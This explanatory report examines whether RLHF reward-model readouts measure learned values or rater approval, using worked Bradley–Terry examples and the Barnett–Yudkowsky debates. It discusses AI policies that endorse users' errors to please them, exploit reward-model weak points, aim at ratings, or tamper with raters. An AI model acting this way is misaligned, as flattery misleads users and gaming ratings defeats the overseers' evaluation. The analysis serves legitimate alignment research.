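# Whether RLHF reward models already aim a policy at concepts the model has learned

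## What a reward model is and what the dispute is about

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. Raters compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to give each response a numerical score that fits those comparisons. They then train the policy, the language model they mean to release, to write responses that score highly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces the standard recipe to a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues and describes RLHF as the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models.

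The reward model is usually a language model too. Developers take one already trained on a large amount of text and add a single small layer, the readout, which turns the model's internal summary of a response into the score. The dispute is about how much this layer does. Some people hold that it already connects what the model has learned about human values to what the trained policy pursues. Others reply that the readout is trained on raters' choices, so it measures what raters approve of, and that a policy trained on the score need not pursue either the values or the approval.

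Suppose a user writes that 18 − 12 = 5 and asks what the assistant thinks. One response gives 6, and the other calls the user brilliant and agrees on 5. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong et al., 2025) uses this example and finds that models which get such sums right when nobody suggests a wrong answer have distinct internal patterns for agreeing with a true claim and agreeing with a false one. So the model contains the information that separates the honest response from the flattering one. But the readout learns from people's choices between responses, and some people choose flattery. The two sides disagree about which of these responses the score rewards.

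Existing reward models favor correcting a user's error on some prompts and endorsing it on others. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used factual questions in which the user leans towards a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The endorsing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. The researchers instructed a model to write each kind of response, so these figures do not show how often a policy would produce either kind.

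### Hidden states and concept directions

Developers first pretrain a language model by training it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) divides such a model into two parts. The larger part, the backbone, reads the text so far and produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers that summarises the text. The other part converts the hidden state into a probability for each possible next word. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama models, on which many public reward models build, the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so one can picture it as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions.

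Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. The recipe that Vennemeyer and colleagues follow is short. Collect responses that show a behaviour, such as agreeing with a false claim, and responses that do not. Record the hidden state for each, average within each group, and subtract:

v = (mean hidden state with the behaviour) − (mean hidden state without it)

The vector v is the concept direction. The test is to multiply each entry of a new response's hidden state by the matching entry of v and add up the products. A large total should mean that the behaviour is present.

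In the early layers of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the directions for genuine agreement and for agreement with an error were nearly identical (a cosine of about 0.99, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated), so those layers represented little more than agreement itself. By layer 25 the cosine had dropped to about 0.07. In the middle layers, a direction could rank a random example of its behaviour above a random example without it more than 97 percent of the time. Adding the direction for false agreement to the hidden state while the model wrote its answer made false agreement more common and left genuine agreement almost unchanged, so the direction influences the answer.

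The Qwen model in this experiment had already gone through instruction training, so the result does not isolate what the model learned from pretraining alone. The two directions also moved partly back together from about layer 30 onward. Because a reward model's readout takes its input from the last layer, a distinction that is clear in the middle of the network may be less clear where the score is computed.

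### From raters' choices to a score

To collect preference labels, developers sample two or more responses to the same prompt and ask a rater which is better. Each label records the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the labels usually come from human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both. Human raters follow written instructions and are often paid per item. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI selected raters partly because they agreed with its researchers' judgements, and that about half of the raters it worked with were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals.

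A label records a rater's judgement, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts with the answer key of a mathematics dataset. Time pressure and ambiguity affect the judgement, and a rater may reward a confident tone in a wrong answer. Developers want to reward an intended concept, here a correct and honest answer, but the labels record rater approval, meaning the choices raters in fact make, including their predictable mistakes. The evidence on how far the two differ is mixed. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that the preference data it studied favoured responses matching the user's beliefs, other things equal, and also favoured truthful ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows the finding. Across three datasets, the preferred responses were only somewhat more validating on average, ties were common, and the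 largest margins often fell where agreement was appropriate.

The readout turns a hidden state into a score by a weighted sum:

r = w·h + b

Here h is the hidden state at the last token of the response, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and w·h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the readout (w and b together) has 4,097. The vector w is called the readout direction. Moving the hidden state along w raises the score, and moving it at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, therefore treats w as the axis along which to analyse everything the reward model does.

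If the hidden state had only two entries, one for whether the answer is correct and one for whether it agrees with the user, the honest response to the sum would be (1, 0) and the flattering response (0, 1). With w = (2, 1) and b = 0, the honest response scores 2 and the flattering one scores 1. With w = (1, 1.4) and the same b, the honest response scores 1 and the flattering one scores 1.4. The hidden states are the same in both cases and represent correctness and agreement separately. The ranking changes only because the weights change, and the weights come from the labels.

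They come from the labels through the Bradley–Terry loss. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A gap of 0 means even odds, and a gap of 1 means about 73 percent of raters pick A. For each label the loss is −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss. The loss depends only on gaps, so the constant b cancels, and adding ten points to every score would not change it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the trained reward model as a proxy built from comparisons, with no absolute scale.

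If a share p of raters choose the flattering response in a single pair, and d is the flattering score minus the honest one, the average loss is −p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln σ(−d). Its slope is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = p, or d = ln(p / (1 − p)). If 60 percent of raters pick the flattery, the loss is lowest at a gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4), about 0.4 in flattery's favour, which the weights (1, 1.4) produce. This calculation does not depend on which answer to the sum is correct. But a real reward model has to fit many thousands of pairs with one set of weights, and raters may well pick the right answer on most sums. Those labels also affect w, so the result for one pair may not hold.

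Each training step shifts the readout w towards the chosen hidden state and away from the rejected one. The shift is proportional to 1 − σ(d), where d is now the chosen score minus the rejected score; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the same weighting. In the two-entry example, a rater who picks the flattery shifts w by some multiple of (−1, 1), which lowers the weight on correctness and raises the weight on agreement. The factor 1 − σ(d) is about 0.05 when the model already ranks the pair as the rater did by three points, and about 0.95 when it ranks the pair the other way by three points. A rater's mistake therefore shifts w most when the reward model had confidently preferred the honest answer.

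Reward model training usually changes the backbone as well as the readout. *CRISP* (2026) builds a reward model for cultural propriety by attaching a readout with random starting weights to two Qwen models and fine-tuning the full backbone along with it. Razin and colleagues likewise count the backbone among the trainable parts of a standard reward model. The labels therefore change the hidden states as well as the weights that read them, so the score cannot be treated as a reading of fixed pretrained understanding. This complicates claims on both sides of the dispute.

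### Training the policy on the score

In the last stage, the policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. They repeat this over many prompts and may collect new labels on the updated policy's responses.

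The reward model and the policy are normally separate sets of weights, even when both derive from the same model. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026), for example, builds the reward model from the same fine-tuned language model that it later trains as the policy, but replaces the word-predicting layer with a linear readout and trains a second set of adapter weights for the reward model. During reinforcement learning, the policy receives one number per response from the reward model. It does not receive the hidden state behind that number, including anything that state represents about honesty or flattery. The policy may well have similar concepts, since it went through similar pretraining, but the score does not identify any of them.

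This design is still standard in 2026, though others are now in use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes the typical architecture as a pretrained language model with a linear projection to one number, at sizes from 350 million to 70 billion parameters. *RRC* (2026) counts it as one of two mainstream types, the other being generative reward models, which write out a judgement in words. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) adds a third type, general-purpose language models prompted to act as judges, and describes linear-readout models as needing little compute and often performing well on data like their training data.

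### Understanding a value and caring about it

A model understands a value if it represents that value well enough to sort cases by it. A model that separates honest answers from flattering ones, across many topics and phrasings, understands honesty in this sense. A model cares about a value if its choices aim at that value. The difference is hard to see from ordinary behaviour. A policy may answer 6 because correctness guides its choice, or because answers of that sort earned high scores in training. The two explanations predict different behaviour only where a wrong answer would score better, or where the situation is unlike anything in training.

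This distinction has come up before in arguments about AI risk. Matthew Barnett's 2023 essay *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* addresses Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, three writers associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long been pessimistic about AI alignment. As Barnett paraphrases them, the hard part was always getting an AI to care about human values, so GPT-4's evident grasp of those values settles little. Barnett accepts that understanding values is different from caring about them, and does not claim that GPT-4 cares. But he argues that these writers had also expected an intermediate step to be hard, namely specifying human values as an explicit function that anyone can query. Such a function can serve as a training target because it returns a verdict on any outcome, whereas an AI that merely understands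 human values might lie about them or stay silent. Barnett thought GPT-4 was approaching a function of this kind, with roughly the quality of an average human's judgment.

A reward model is a function that takes any response and returns a number. Beren Millidge's essay *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) is one of the clearer statements of the hopeful view of reward models. He points out that a linear layer on top of a capable model often works well as a reward model. He infers that judging outcomes is easy compared with bringing them about, because a model picks up human values almost automatically when it learns from human text. He describes the layer as sitting on the same model that acts, which suits his argument, but the reward model and the policy usually have separate weights. He also grants that a policy optimised directly against a reward model may find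 its weak points, and that he does not fully understand how to instil values in a system trained by trial and error.

The dispute contains two questions that people often argue as one: whether the readout measures the intended concept, and whether a policy trained on the score comes to pursue what the readout measures. Casper and colleagues question the measurement. They argue that the reward model learns from human approval, not from any record of what is truly desirable, so a policy can exploit the difference. Joe Carlsmith has doubts about the second question. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, he writes that an AI can know what honesty means without being motivated by it, but he thinks that having such concepts early in training makes them more likely to end up shaping its motives. He observes that natural selection could not shape human motives through a concept of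 genetic fitness, because humans lacked one until recently.

A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the other. If the readout measures rater approval and the policy pursues it faithfully, the assistant will agree that 18 − 12 = 5 whenever enough raters would like it to. If the readout measures honesty well but the policy learns a habit that merely correlated with high scores, its sums will be right in training but may be wrong elsewhere. The hopeful view needs both answers to be yes, at least approximately, across the situations in which people will use the policy.

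## The case that a small readout is enough

The hopeful view rests on four claims. Pretraining on human text gives a language model concepts of good and bad conduct. A very small layer can use those concepts to give any response a usable score. Specifying human values, which many people expected to be among the hardest parts of making AI safe, therefore takes almost no work. Finally, a policy trained on the score comes to pursue the concepts behind it.

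Hardly anyone defends the whole chain in that form. The essays by Millidge and Barnett come closest, but neither makes the last claim. Some of the best experimental support comes from Razin and colleagues, who set out to explain why some reward models rank responses better than others and had no stake in the argument about values.

### What one weight in two million can do

In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the readout direction w has 4,096 weights, or roughly one in every two million. At two bytes per weight, the readout takes up about 8 kilobytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the rest of the model.

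A weighted sum of this size cannot compute whether 18 − 12 is 6 or whether a response is flattering, so if it ranks responses well, the hidden state must already contain the information it uses. The cleanest test is to freeze the pretrained model and train only the readout. Razin and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models with a frozen backbone performed competitively.

But a readout with 4,096 weights is small only in comparison with the model. It satisfies a preference label when w·(h_chosen − h_rejected) is positive. If 4,096 labels have linearly independent difference vectors, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, some w satisfies every label, even if the raters chose at random. With 8,192 pairs in general position, some w still satisfies every label for half of all the possible ways the raters could have chosen. So the readout's accuracy on unseen pairs is evidence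 that the hidden state contains a concept of quality, but its agreement with a few thousand training labels is not.

The readout is also the same size whatever it measures. A direction for honesty takes 4,096 numbers, and so does a direction for agreeing with the user or for sounding confident. One participant in the online discussion of Barnett's essay argued more generally that a better model of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including the wrong ones, so what matters is how easy the desired goal is to specify relative to its rivals. The readout's parameter count doesn't measure that relative difficulty.

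### Judging as easier than acting

Millidge's 2024 essay starts from a conjecture, made in passing in a paper on RLHF, that reward models usually generalise better than policies. This counts against a familiar worry among AI safety writers that a system's capabilities will generalise further than its alignment, so that it grows more powerful while pursuing an ever worse proxy for what its developers wanted. Millidge reasons that if judging outcomes is easier than achieving them, a system's grasp of values should keep pace with its capabilities.

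His evidence from practice is that small reward layers succeed and that developers spend little effort on them. This is a fair observation, but it reflects developers' satisfaction as well as the reward models' judgement. The public reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested still favoured endorsing a user's mistake on many prompts.

He also appeals to complexity theory, where checking a proof generally takes far less work than finding one. In a directly relevant experiment, Razin and colleagues trained reward models on a 1-billion-parameter language model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but generally hard to find. Reward models that took their score from the language model's own word probabilities scored the valid route higher in 99.3 percent of unseen test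 pairs, and models with a linear readout did so in 98.0 percent. Yet the first kind never produced a valid route when prompted to write one out.

They also prove that such a model can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while its chance of producing a correct answer grows by no more than a factor of e^(δ/β), where β is a fixed scaling constant. With δ and β both equal to 1, a model that began with one success in a million tries could rank every correct answer above every incorrect one while still succeeding fewer than three times in a million.

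So a model can learn to judge answers to a task it cannot do itself, as Millidge's argument requires. But a program can check a route against the definition of a valid one, and every label in the experiment was correct. Honesty and kindness have no comparable definition, so the standard comes from raters, whose choices are sometimes wrong.

Millidge's point about uncertainty has a similar gap. He observes that a judge that is unsure about an outcome can assume it is bad, whereas an agent has to explore to get anywhere. But an ordinary readout's score, w·h + b, keeps rising as the hidden state moves along w, however far that state is from anything raters have seen, so developers would have to add this caution separately.

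His comparisons with people are probably the weakest part of his argument. He thinks most human troubles come from not knowing what one wants or failing to get it, and few from mistaking a bad situation for a good one. He also says young children know what they want long before they can bring it about. But unlike a child judging its own wants, a reward model has to judge on behalf of other people, from a record of choices they made while reading quickly.

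Millidge expects weak points in a reward model to cause the most trouble when the policy optimises without restraint and has much greater representational power than the reward model, a gap he says is typical of current systems. He considers it trivial to make an agent that plans explicitly plan for a specified value function, but he is puzzled by how values take hold in an agent that learns habits from reward. RLHF mostly trains policies in the second way, so his reservation is about the step from the reward model's score to the policy.

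### Why a linear readout copes with new wording

A language model can act as a reward model without any readout, because the probability it assigns to a response already works as a score:

r = β ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to response y after prompt x, π_ref is the same probability for the model before training, and β is the scaling constant from above. Direct preference optimisation, a common alternative to RLHF, trains a policy on this score without a separate reward model. Earlier researchers had noticed that such scores rank unfamiliar responses worse than a linear readout does, even with the same starting model, labels and Bradley–Terry loss. Razin and colleagues investigated why in a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations.

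Their analysis first holds the hidden states fixed and follows a single training step on a single label. For a linear readout, the score of some other response with hidden state h changes by

Δr = η (1 − σ(d)) × h·(h_chosen − h_rejected)

where η is the step size and d, as before, is the chosen score minus the rejected score. Only hidden states appear in the formula. Return to the two-entry example, with the honest response at (1, 0), the flattering one at (0, 1), and a rater who picks the honest one. The difference vector is (1, −1). An honest response in quite different words might have the hidden state (0.9, 0.1), and its score rises by 0.8 times η(1 − σ(d)), although no rater ever saw it.

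Token probabilities behave differently because they must add up to 1, so raising the probability of one wording of an answer leaves less for the others. Suppose that, where the answer goes, the model gives "6" a probability of 0.5, "six" 0.4 and some other word 0.1. If the chosen response contains "6", the researchers' formula gives a coefficient of +0.42 for "6" and −0.48 for "six". Training the model to prefer "6" therefore lowers its score for "six", even though both are correct.

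They then prove a sharper result for a simplified case in which every training response is a single token. A score built from token probabilities ranks pairs of unseen tokens with 50 percent accuracy, the same as chance, however long training lasts. A linear readout converges towards the direction that separates the chosen from the rejected hidden states by the widest margin, so it eventually ranks correctly every new pair that this direction ranks correctly. The readout gains nothing if the hidden states do not separate good responses from bad ones.

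To test the idea, the researchers took questions asking a model whether it agreed with a statement, and wrote four responses that agreed and four that disagreed. Starting from four small language models, they trained both kinds of reward model, the linear readout and the token-probability version, to prefer agreement. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the linear readout still scored 100 percent, while the token-probability version scored about 2 percent, far worse than guessing.

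On the paraphrases alone, the widest-margin direction ranked every pair correctly for instruction-trained models and about 97 percent of pairs correctly for models that had only been pretrained. The result for pretrained models is good evidence that pretraining alone makes a concept available to a linear layer, though the concept tested, agreement, is a very simple one.

A larger comparison used six instruction-trained language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of preference labels, UltraFeedback for general chat and RewardMATH for solutions to math problems. Each figure is the share of pairs that the reward model ranked the same way as the labels.

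| Trained on | Tested on | Linear readout | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Unseen pairs from the same data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same kind of pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Unseen pairs from the same data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics pairs from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
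| Mathematics | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The linear readout does better when only the wording changes, but its advantage disappears or reverses when the subject changes. The researchers do not claim to know why.

The mathematics rows are a problem for the hopeful view. A readout that ranks mathematics solutions almost perfectly does no better than chance on chat and code, though the starting models had surely seen plenty of both in pretraining. If fitting a readout amounted to finding the model's general notion of a good response, some of that skill should have carried over. Instead, the training seems to have found whatever separated good mathematics solutions from bad ones. The models are small and the labels were narrow, so the result may weaken with broader data, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that models acquire judgement from pretraining alone.

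### The exchange over Barnett's essay

The argument about how hard it is to specify values is older than RLHF. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett recalls a 2017 talk in which Nate Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse sets a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, because its objective left out everything else Mickey cared about. Soares named learning the right objective and making sure the AI really optimises it as two critical pieces of work. Barnett uses the talk as part of his evidence that Soares and his colleagues expected both to be hard.

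Barnett thinks GPT-4 already gives people most of a usable value function. He later argued that this would matter because the output of one particular function is a simple thing to get an AI to care about, while human values are very complicated. The complexity of human values would then no longer be a separate obstacle.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what a person would approve of. He said the complexity of values mattered because someone has to get that complexity into the AI's preferences, and an AI can predict human values without sharing them. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine. Barnett answered that he had separated specifying values from understanding them, so Yudkowsky was rebutting a claim he had not made.

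Yudkowsky and Barnett came closer to their real disagreement in 2024. Yudkowsky objected that nobody can hand an AI a function directly. The function has to exist physically, perhaps as a person pressing a button, and an AI that experiments will find that drugging the person also gets the button pressed. Barnett thinks supervisors can stay in control and judge outputs accurately, partly because evaluation is easier than generation and partly because other AI tools can help them. A reward model fits Yudkowsky's description fairly well, since it is a physical stand-in for a value function.

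Soares argued that answering ethical dilemmas as well as an ordinary person is the wrong standard of success, because it does not single out a concept that stays good when something powerful optimises for it. He cited an old thought experiment of Yudkowsky's in which an AI cannot tell whether its objective is what people value or what they give a thumbs-up. The AI could find out by making something that looks good to people but is not. If they rate it highly, the objective was the thumbs-up. Barnett answered that GPT-4 can nearly match whatever ability ordinary people have to single out such concepts. Soares replied that people do not have that ability either, at least not in a form anyone could connect to a superintelligent optimiser.

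Rob Bensinger argued that values should be harder to instil in an AI than facts. Reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, because its predictions fail, but an AI with bad preferences can predict chemistry as well as one with good preferences. A commenter posting as 1a3orn objected that developers choose what training penalises, and can make it penalise bad conduct as firmly as bad predictions. Bensinger then described an AI whose developers want it to maximise the amount of diamond, but which wants to calculate digits of pi and believes that producing diamond will help it do so. It earns the same reward as an AI that wants to maximise diamond, so training does not favour either one.

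1a3orn's point seems right for behavior that training can observe. But Bensinger's example concerns motives that produce identical behavior during training, which a score cannot tell apart. How often that happens is an empirical question, and the evidence on what policies come to pursue appears later in this report.

Less prominent participants made the point closest to the readout. One summarised the optimistic case as the discovery of a very short instruction that roughly picks out human values, which is to call GPT and ask what is good. Barnett accepted this as a reasonably accurate summary of the discussion. A sceptic replied that dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers is an equally short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves part of the alignment problem. Someone else called the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a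 language model built into the AI could share its whole train of thought.

RLHF falls somewhere between the two. The reward model processes the full prompt and response and returns a score immediately, but the policy receives only that score.

Both sides conceded more than the tone of the discussion suggests. Barnett says the evidence on how hard it is to make an AI care is weak in both directions. Yudkowsky allows that a perfect evaluator could simplify some approaches, though he thinks those would still fail because nobody knows how to make an AI pursue anything in particular. Bensinger acknowledges that he and Yudkowsky did not expect language ability at GPT-4's level so early. None of them thinks the existence of a good value function shows that any AI cares about what the function measures.

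### How far each claim holds

The claim about pretrained concepts has the best support, at least for concepts close to everyday text. Agreement shows up in models that have only gone through pretraining, and Vennemeyer and colleagues could separate genuine agreement from flattery in the middle layers of an instruction-trained model. It is less clear whether the claim extends to everything people might want from a powerful AI. In a footnote, Soares (posting as So8res) says the right long-term target is harder for an AI to represent at all, because people have written far less about what an excellent future would look like than about happy people.

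A small readout can extract a usable judgement near the training data. A 75 percent match on unseen chat pairs is useful, but the match drops to 62 percent on mathematics and code, which is weak. Developers can presumably do better with larger models and broader labels, but the mathematics result shows that high accuracy in one area doesn't guarantee any accuracy in another.

The argument partly assumes that the intended concept is easy to specify. The 4,096 weights take little space to store, but their values come from raters' choices, including choices that favor flattery. The argument needs some reason to expect the weights to pick out the intended concept anyway, and John Wentworth's *Alignment by Default* is an attempt to give one.

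The step from the score to what the policy pursues is an assumption throughout.

The labels also usually train the backbone's roughly 8 billion weights, not just the tiny readout layer. The Bradley–Terry loss falls fastest when the chosen response's hidden state moves along the readout weights w and the rejected one moves the opposite way. Suppose w = (2, 1), which scores the honest response at 2 and the flattering one at 1, and the rater chose the flattering one. If training leaves w alone and moves each hidden state by half of w in those directions, the flattering response goes from (0, 1) to (1, 1.5) and scores 3.5, while the honest one goes from (1, 0) to (0, −0.5) and scores −0.5. The first entry, which used to represent correctness, still gets twice as much weight as the second, so inspecting w alone would not reveal that this entry is now 1 for the flattering response and 0 for the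 honest one.

A real backbone cannot move individual hidden states so freely, because the same weights produce all of them and large shifts would disturb its other abilities. Razin and colleagues found the pattern their theory predicts even though they trained every weight, so tuning the backbone does not undo the readout's advantage on new wording. Their experiments do not separate the accuracy due to pretraining from the accuracy due to tuning, and the claim that values take little learning beyond pretraining depends on that split. Reward models with a frozen backbone are better evidence for the claim, because the labels can change only the readout.

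## What rater labels make the readout measure

As with a single pair, the loss over a whole dataset is lowest when each pair's score gap equals the log-odds of the raters' choice, so the scores that minimize the loss also reproduce the raters' predictable mistakes.

Suppose raters compare each pair of responses i and j many times, and a share p_ij of them choose i. The average loss on that pair splits into two parts:

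loss = H(p_ij) + KL(p_ij, σ(r_i − r_j))

H(p_ij), the entropy of the choice, measures how much the raters disagree with one another, and no set of scores can change it. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability lies from another. It is zero when the model predicts exactly the share of raters who choose i, and positive otherwise. So the loss on the whole dataset reaches its minimum when, for every pair,

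r_i − r_j = ln( p_ij / (1 − p_ij) )

This needs enough labels to estimate each share accurately, a model flexible enough to produce the score gaps, and rater choices that some set of scores can reproduce. If people prefer i to j, j to k and k to i, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences, and the trained scores are a compromise.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) starts from a result of this kind, which it credits to earlier work by Skalse and colleagues. Because σ is one-to-one, the raters' choice probabilities determine the difference in value between any two outcomes, and therefore every value up to one shared constant. Enough comparisons therefore recover what raters value if, as the proof assumes, raters choose according to the true value of what they judge, with some randomness.

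That assumption fails when raters err predictably. Let V_i be the value a response really has for them and E_i their predictable error about it, such as extra credit for agreeing with them. Their log-odds of preferring response i to response j are (V_i + E_i) − (V_j + E_j), so the best-fitting score is V + E plus a constant. An error cancels only when it is the same for both responses. Random slips that are equally likely on every pair are a milder problem, because they shrink the gaps between scores without adding a term.

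### Two features and two kinds of pair

In this version of the two-entry hidden state, the first entry still represents whether the response is correct, but the second now represents whether the rater welcomes it. Each entry is 1 or 0. Developers want the score to measure only correctness.

Raters see two types of pair. In type A pairs, one response is correct and welcome and the other is wrong and unwelcome. Raters choose the correct one 90 percent of the time. In type B pairs, one response is correct but unwelcome and the other is wrong but welcome, as when a user is sure that 18 − 12 = 5. Here raters choose the correct one only 40 percent of the time. The two log-odds give two equations:

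w_correct + w_welcome = ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.20

w_correct − w_welcome = ln(0.4 / 0.6) ≈ −0.41

Adding them and halving gives a weight of about 0.90 for correct, and the weight for welcome is then about 1.30. A response that is both correct and welcome scores 2.20, a wrong but welcome one scores 1.30, a correct but unwelcome one scores 0.90, and one that is neither scores 0.

This readout has learned something about correctness. It ranks the correct answer first when both answers are equally welcome, and ranks a correct and welcome answer above all others. It fails only when the correct answer is unwelcome, so a developer who tested it mostly on neutral questions could easily miss the fault.

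A readout with a weight on correctness alone would fit the same labels worse. If the two types of pair are equally common, raters choose the correct response 65 percent of the time overall. The best such readout sets its weight to about 0.62 and has an average loss of 0.65, compared with 0.50 for the readout that also has a weight on welcome. Training therefore moves the readout away from the intended concept, because correctness alone predicts raters' choices less well than correctness and welcome together.

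The same 40 percent could come from four raters in ten who always pick the correct answer and six who never do, or from raters who each choose inconsistently. The loss and the resulting weights are the same in both cases.

### When the labels leave the choice open

Developers who distrust the type B labels might train on type A pairs alone, where raters are right 90 percent of the time. But in those pairs the correct and welcome features always occur together, so the labels determine only the sum of their contributions to the score gap, which must be 2.20. A split of 2.20 for correct and 0 for welcome fits perfectly, and so does a split of 0 for correct and 2.20 for welcome.

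The split that training reaches then depends on the size of each feature in the hidden state. Suppose the entry for correctness is 3 for a correct response, and the entry for welcome is 1 for a welcome one. The two responses in a type A pair differ by the vector (3, 1), and each step of gradient descent changes w by a multiple of that vector, so a readout that starts from zero has the form k × (3, 1). Correctness contributes 3k × 3 = 9k to the gap, and welcome contributes k × 1 = k. The loss is lowest when the total gap, 10k, is 2.20, which makes the contributions 1.98 and 0.22, a split of 9 to 1. The ratio is 9 rather than 3 because a feature's size affects both its entry in the hidden state and the weight that training gives it.

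On a type B pair, this readout puts the correct answer ahead by 1.98 − 0.22 = 1.76, so the predicted share of raters who choose it is 85 percent. If welcome is the larger feature, the numbers swap and the predicted share falls to 15 percent. If the two features are equally large, it is 50 percent.

| | Trained on both types | Type A only, "correct" larger | Type A only, "welcome" larger |
|---|---|---|---|
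| Score: correct and welcome | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Score: correct but unwelcome | 0.90 | 1.98 | 0.22 |
| Score: wrong but welcome | 1.30 | 0.22 | 1.98 |
| Score: wrong and unwelcome | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted choice of the correct answer, type A | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Predicted choice of the correct answer, type B | 40% | 85% | 15% |

All three readouts make the same predictions about type A pairs, so no test on fresh type A pairs can tell them apart. A small penalty on large weights, which developers often add to the loss, favours the same direction as starting from zero. A readout that starts from random weights keeps whatever part of those weights lies at right angles to (3, 1), because no type A label can change that part.

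The 85 percent figure holds only if the training data contain no type B pairs. Once training includes them, the loss again has its single minimum at 0.90 and 1.30, whatever the features' sizes in the hidden state, and size affects only how long training takes to get there. A hundred type B labels are enough to reveal the bias, because the standard error on the raters' log-odds is then about 0.2, which puts −0.41 two standard errors below even odds. So a large "correct" feature from pretraining protects the score if developers can exclude the labels on which raters are predictably wrong, which requires some other way of telling when raters are wrong.

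### Yudkowsky's argument about rater error

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a general form of this argument in item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for expecting advanced AI to end in catastrophe, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so, he argues, a system that learns faithfully from their feedback learns an inaccurate description of human preferences. The best predictive explanation of raters' answers also predicts the high ratings they give to cases that fool them. He concludes that an AI which perfectly learned and perfectly maximised whatever the ratings measure would kill the raters.

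The two-feature example supports the middle of this argument. A weight of 1.30 on welcome is part of the best explanation of the labels, and a reward model that left it out would be a worse model of the raters. The restriction to "compactly describable" errors matters, because a readout with 4,096 weights can learn an error that lines up with a direction in the hidden state but not thousands of unrelated quirks. Agreement with a user's mistake seems to have such a direction, at least in the middle layers of the model that Vennemeyer and colleagues examined. An error without one would act more like noise on a frozen readout. Tuning the backbone weakens this protection, since training can then build new directions.

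The derivation does not establish the last step, from a mistaken score to dead operators. That step also requires a score that is badly wrong in some places and an optimiser strong enough to find them.

Wentworth and Tyre (2023) debate that step in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*. Eli Tyre asks why a reward model that is slightly off in a predictable direction should be catastrophic. John Wentworth agrees that a small error everywhere would do no great harm, but he thinks human ratings are spectacularly wrong in many situations. As everyday evidence, he says that people's ratings of how happy an activity makes them match poorly when made before, during and after it. He might spend 95 percent of a day at a theme park waiting in lines, but the lines would take up perhaps 30 percent of his memory of it. This is good evidence that ratings are flawed but weak evidence about the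 extreme cases his argument depends on, and he offers it only to build intuition.

The readout with weights 0.90 and 1.30 illustrates his distinction. It reproduces the raters' choices on every pair they saw. But a wrong response twice as welcome as any in the data, if one were possible, would score 2.60, higher than the best correct answer the raters judged.

### Aiming at the ratings or at what they stand for

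Wentworth also expects the system trained on the ratings to form a recognisably human concept of happiness, and he thinks it would do so even without labels. But he does not expect the system's planning to aim at that concept. Training rewards high ratings, so wherever ratings and happiness differ during training, a system that aims at ratings earns more reward. The system should therefore end up aimed at its own concept of the rating process.

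This claim is true of a reward model almost by construction, because the loss measures only how well the model predicts ratings. When applied to the policy, it is a claim about motive and assumes that the policy has an internal search process with some concept as its target.

Tyre has several doubts. He thinks a very large number of examples might pin down a concept in every respect that matters to people, even if the concept stays fuzzy. He also points out that the ratings reward a mixture of looking good and being good, so the system should end up partly motivated to be good. He suspects that simple rules such as "don't hurt people" would take hold early in training, before the system has a detailed model of its raters, and might survive.

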